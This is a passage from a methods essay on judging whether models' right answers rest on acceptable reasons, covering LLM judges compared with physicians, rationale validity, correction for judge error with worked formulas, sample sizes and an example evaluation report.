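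In the study by Bassett and colleagues, the judges were three language models, which were about one point stricter than the physicians on a five-point scale. Their scores for reasoning had a correlation of 0.66 with the physicians' scores, but the weighted kappa was only 0.40, which would fail the 0.60 threshold set by Agha and colleagues. Specialists who rescored 30 of the responses without seeing the patients' records would also fail, at 0.31. If experts disagree this much, 0.60 may be too high for any judge to reach, and the evaluators should probably improve the written standard first.

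The same study is a good reason to fix the pass mark before seeing the results. The researchers rescaled the judges' scores to match the physicians' using isotonic regression, which fits a conversion that never reverses the order of two scores. Before the conversion, between 10% and 18% of each model's cases fell below the safety threshold of 2. After it, at most 2% of any model's cases fell below a new threshold of 2.5. The researchers reported both figures and explained that the new threshold was stricter in effect. But someone who could choose the threshold after seeing the results could make the same model look worrying or safe.

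### Answers and reasons in one table

To reach a verdict on the model, evaluators need to compare the reasons behind its right answers with those behind its wrong ones. If judges accept the reasons behind 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, an acceptable reason doesn't help anyone decide when to rely on the model. Many studies nevertheless examine only the reasons behind right answers. Tung and colleagues exclude wrong answers deliberately, arguing that when a prediction is wrong, finding out why matters more than assessing its trustworthiness. This makes sense for someone looking for shortcuts that accuracy has hidden.

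Lee and colleagues found something similar. They trained four small models to write a short rationale before answering. They called a rationale valid if its claims matched the picture and the answer followed from it, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives the average shares across the four models.

| | Valid rationale | Invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before training | 32.9% | 23.4% |
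| Wrong answer, before training | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Right answer, after training | 58.9% | 15.4% |
| Wrong answer, after training | 19.9% | 5.9% |

After training, between 74% and 81% of each model's wrong answers had valid rationales, compared with 72% to 83% of its right answers. Answers with valid rationales were right 75% of the time, and those with invalid rationales 72%, so a rationale's validity was a very weak indicator of whether the answer was right.

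Part of the explanation is what the researchers counted as valid. They told the automatic judge to check claims about the picture, and not to reject a rationale just because it disagreed with the evaluation. A picture may contain a coffee machine, as the model wrote, and "persuasive" may follow from the model's description, even though most viewers did not find the picture persuasive. The training probably contributed too, because the small models learned from example rationales that larger models wrote after being told the right answer, so the examples justified a given conclusion. Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible, because people disagreed quite a lot even about the pictures that the researchers kept.

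The training also seems to have made the models depend less on the evidence cited in their rationales, even though the rationales became more accurate and more consistent with the answers. Weakening that evidence reduced the models' confidence 75.1% of the time on average before the training and 65.7% of the time after it.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a right answer came with an invalid rationale. Lee and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only right answers. One of these models produced a rationale for why a picture about keeping flammable items away from a gas stove was persuasive, then answered "No", which was correct. In the group of results the researchers examined, 17 of the 21 answers that contradicted their rationales were right.

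A medical study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found the same combination. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of a set of medical image questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians, but 35.5% of its right answers had flawed rationales, most often because it had misread the image. GPT-4V is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

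### Sound reasoning or a scorer who knows the answer

In the hospital study, by contrast, scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning had a correlation of 0.85 across the ten models, and the gap between the two scores was always less than three points. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching.

That conclusion is too strong. According to the study's methods, the judges saw the reference diagnosis and the tested model's output, but not the patient's records or the physicians' reasoning. They could see whether an argument led to the reference diagnosis, but couldn't check the facts it relied on, such as whether the patient's white cell count was really high. A model that recognised a familiar pattern and then wrote a textbook justification for it could score well on both diagnosis and reasoning.

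Mistakes in the reference diagnoses would also raise the correlation, because they would lower both scores. Senior physicians re-diagnosed 20 of the most disputed cases, and measured against their diagnoses, nine of the ten models did better than the original expert panels. The sample was small and chosen for disagreement, and the senior physicians could see the models' diagnoses. But if the senior physicians were right, the judges had been marking down sound reasoning because it led to a diagnosis that the first panel had missed.

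Some correlation is natural, since good reasoning should produce more right diagnoses. It's unclear how much would remain if the judges had the patient's records and didn't know which diagnosis was right. The contrast with the persuasion study may arise largely because Lee and colleagues told their judge to ignore whether the answer was correct. The tasks also differ, since a diagnosis is more a matter of fact than persuasiveness is.

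Agha and colleagues will give their judges the case and the scoring criteria but no ideal answer, because they expect an ideal answer to pull the scores upward. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, a judge without the experts' reasoning gave every model high marks. A reasonable compromise might be to give the judge the facts of the case and the steps that a good answer needs, and to remove the final diagnosis from everything it reads, including, as far as possible, the model's response.

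### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a classifier sorts 900 of 1,000 news articles correctly, and an automatic judge accepts the reasons behind 810 of those 900, or 90%. Suppose also that the judge has the sensitivity (0.938) and specificity (0.737) that Tung and colleagues measured for TOKI on the predictions they labelled themselves.

Let p be the true share of acceptable reasons. The judge accepts most of the good cases and some of the bad ones, so

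observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.90 + 0.737 − 1) ÷ (0.938 + 0.737 − 1) = 0.637 ÷ 0.675, or about 94%. The expected counts are roughly these:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reasons | 797 | 53 | 850 |
| Unacceptable reasons | 13 | 37 | 50 |
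| Total | 810 | 90 | 900 |

The corrected share is higher than the observed one because the judge wrongly rejects 53 good cases and wrongly accepts only 13 bad ones. With a worse judge, the correction can become useless. When Tung and colleagues used the classifier's confidence as the judge on the same predictions, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.03. The formula divides by that sum minus 1, which here is 0.03, so a one-point change in the observed share would move the estimate by 33 points.

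The 94% is also uncertain, because the specificity is based on only 19 bad cases. Its range of about 51% to 88% moves the estimate between about 92% and 95%. Even within that small range, the number of right answers that rest on bad reasons could be anywhere from 42 to 76.

Sensitivity, the rate at which the judge accepts good cases, matters even more here, although it was estimated from 226 good cases. Its plausible range is about 90% to 96%, and varying it alone across that range moves the estimate from 100% down to 91%. Most of the 900 cases are good, so a small change in sensitivity affects many of them. The 95% range is about 89% to nearly 100% after allowing for uncertainty in both error rates and for chance in which 1,000 articles the evaluators drew.

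People can narrow this by checking the judge's work on the classifier itself. Suppose they read all 90 rejected cases and a random 200 of the 810 accepted ones, and find bad reasons in 37 of the rejected cases and 3 of the accepted ones. The 810 accepted cases then probably contain between 4 and 35 bad ones. Adding the 37 gives between 41 and 72, so about 92% to 95% of the 900 right answers rest on acceptable reasons. This requires reading 290 cases, but no error rates borrowed from another model. It assumes the readers are right, so two people should read each case independently.

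### Why error rates may not carry over

Across Tung and colleagues' five datasets, TOKI's sensitivity ranged from 93.8% to 97.4% and its specificity from 63.8% to 77.5%. Applying each dataset's pair of figures to the same 810 acceptances out of 900 gives estimates from 88% to 94%. An evaluator with a threshold of 90% could pass or fail the classifier depending on which dataset's error rates they used.

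Some of this variation comes from differences in how people labelled the datasets. But a judge's specificity also depends on which bad reasons a model has. For example, TOKI is better at catching shortcuts like "Posting" than shortcuts that fit the subject. Two models with the same number of bad reasons could therefore get very different results.

The error rates also depend on the method that produces the record. On posts about mental health, TOKI's sensitivity was 94.1% with LIME explanations and 49.9% with gradient explanations. The error rates are therefore specific to a combination of judge, explanation method, model and data, and changing any of these is a reason to measure them again.

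### How many cases to judge

If 6% of right answers rest on bad reasons, as in the sample that Cho and colleagues labelled, evaluators would need to check about 1,667 right answers on average to find 100 bad cases (100 ÷ 0.06). To be 95% sure of finding 100, they should plan for about 1,950, which means nearly 2,200 inputs for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. If specificity stayed at about 74%, having 100 bad cases would narrow its plausible range from 51–88% to 64–81%.

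Few studies reach this stage. Lee and colleagues tested their judge on 300 new rationales, of which people rejected only 29. The judge accepted 9 of those 29, so its specificity was 69% (with an uncertainty range of roughly 51% to 83%). The researchers describe the judge as conservative because people agreed with 96.4% of its acceptances. But people accepted 90.3% of all the rationales, so they would have agreed with about 90% of a random judge's acceptances.

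Some of the cases people read have to be ones that the automatic judge accepted, because specificity depends on how many bad cases it accepted. Reading only rejected cases would turn up bad cases much faster, since 41% of rejected cases are bad in the worked example, but it would leave that number unknown.

A company may only want to show that one shortcut is rare. If people check n randomly chosen cases and never find the shortcut, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 ÷ n of all cases. To show that it occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, they therefore need to check about 300 and find it in none.

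### When to repeat the test

Retraining the model is the clearest reason to repeat the test, because the new version may reach the same answers in a different way. New kinds of input are another reason. The provider of a language model may also update it without changing its name, so evaluators should record the exact version. Agha and colleagues finalized their list of model versions before generating any responses.

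Changes to a model's setup can matter as much as changes to the model itself. Bassett and colleagues found they had given the models radiology reports as images too small for a person to read. When they reran the cases on the same, unchanged models with readable reports, six of the seven models they compared improved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score rose from 2.90 to 3.28 out of 5.

Judges also need regular checks. Agha and colleagues will recalculate agreement between their human examiners after every 20 to 50 ratings and retrain the examiners if agreement falls too low. An automatic judge doesn't get tired, but a new version may be stricter or more lenient. A small set of cases with settled labels, kept out of training, makes such a change easy to notice.

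### A model report

For the news classifier, the report might read as follows. The threshold, the faithfulness check and the results for wrong answers are invented.

The evaluators drew 1,000 articles at random from those the agency received in October 2026, and the classifier labelled 900 of them correctly. They used LIME to list the ten most influential words in each article. Deleting these words reduced the classifier's confidence much more than deleting ten random words. An automatic judge accepted the reasons behind 810 of the 900 right answers. Two editors then applied the written standard to the 90 rejected cases and a random 200 of the accepted ones. They found unacceptable reasons in 37 of the rejected cases and 3 of the accepted ones. The evaluators estimate that about 850 of the 900 right answers (94%) rest on acceptable reasons, with a 95% interval of 92% to 95%. This meets the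 requirement they set in September, that the lower end of the interval be at least 90%. The editors also read all 100 wrong answers and accepted the reasons behind 60, so the classifier was right in about 93% of the cases with acceptable reasons and 56% of those with unacceptable ones. Most of the unacceptable reasons were the names of reporters and days of the week. The result does not cover articles from other agencies or in other languages, and the evaluators will repeat the test whenever the developers retrain the classifier.
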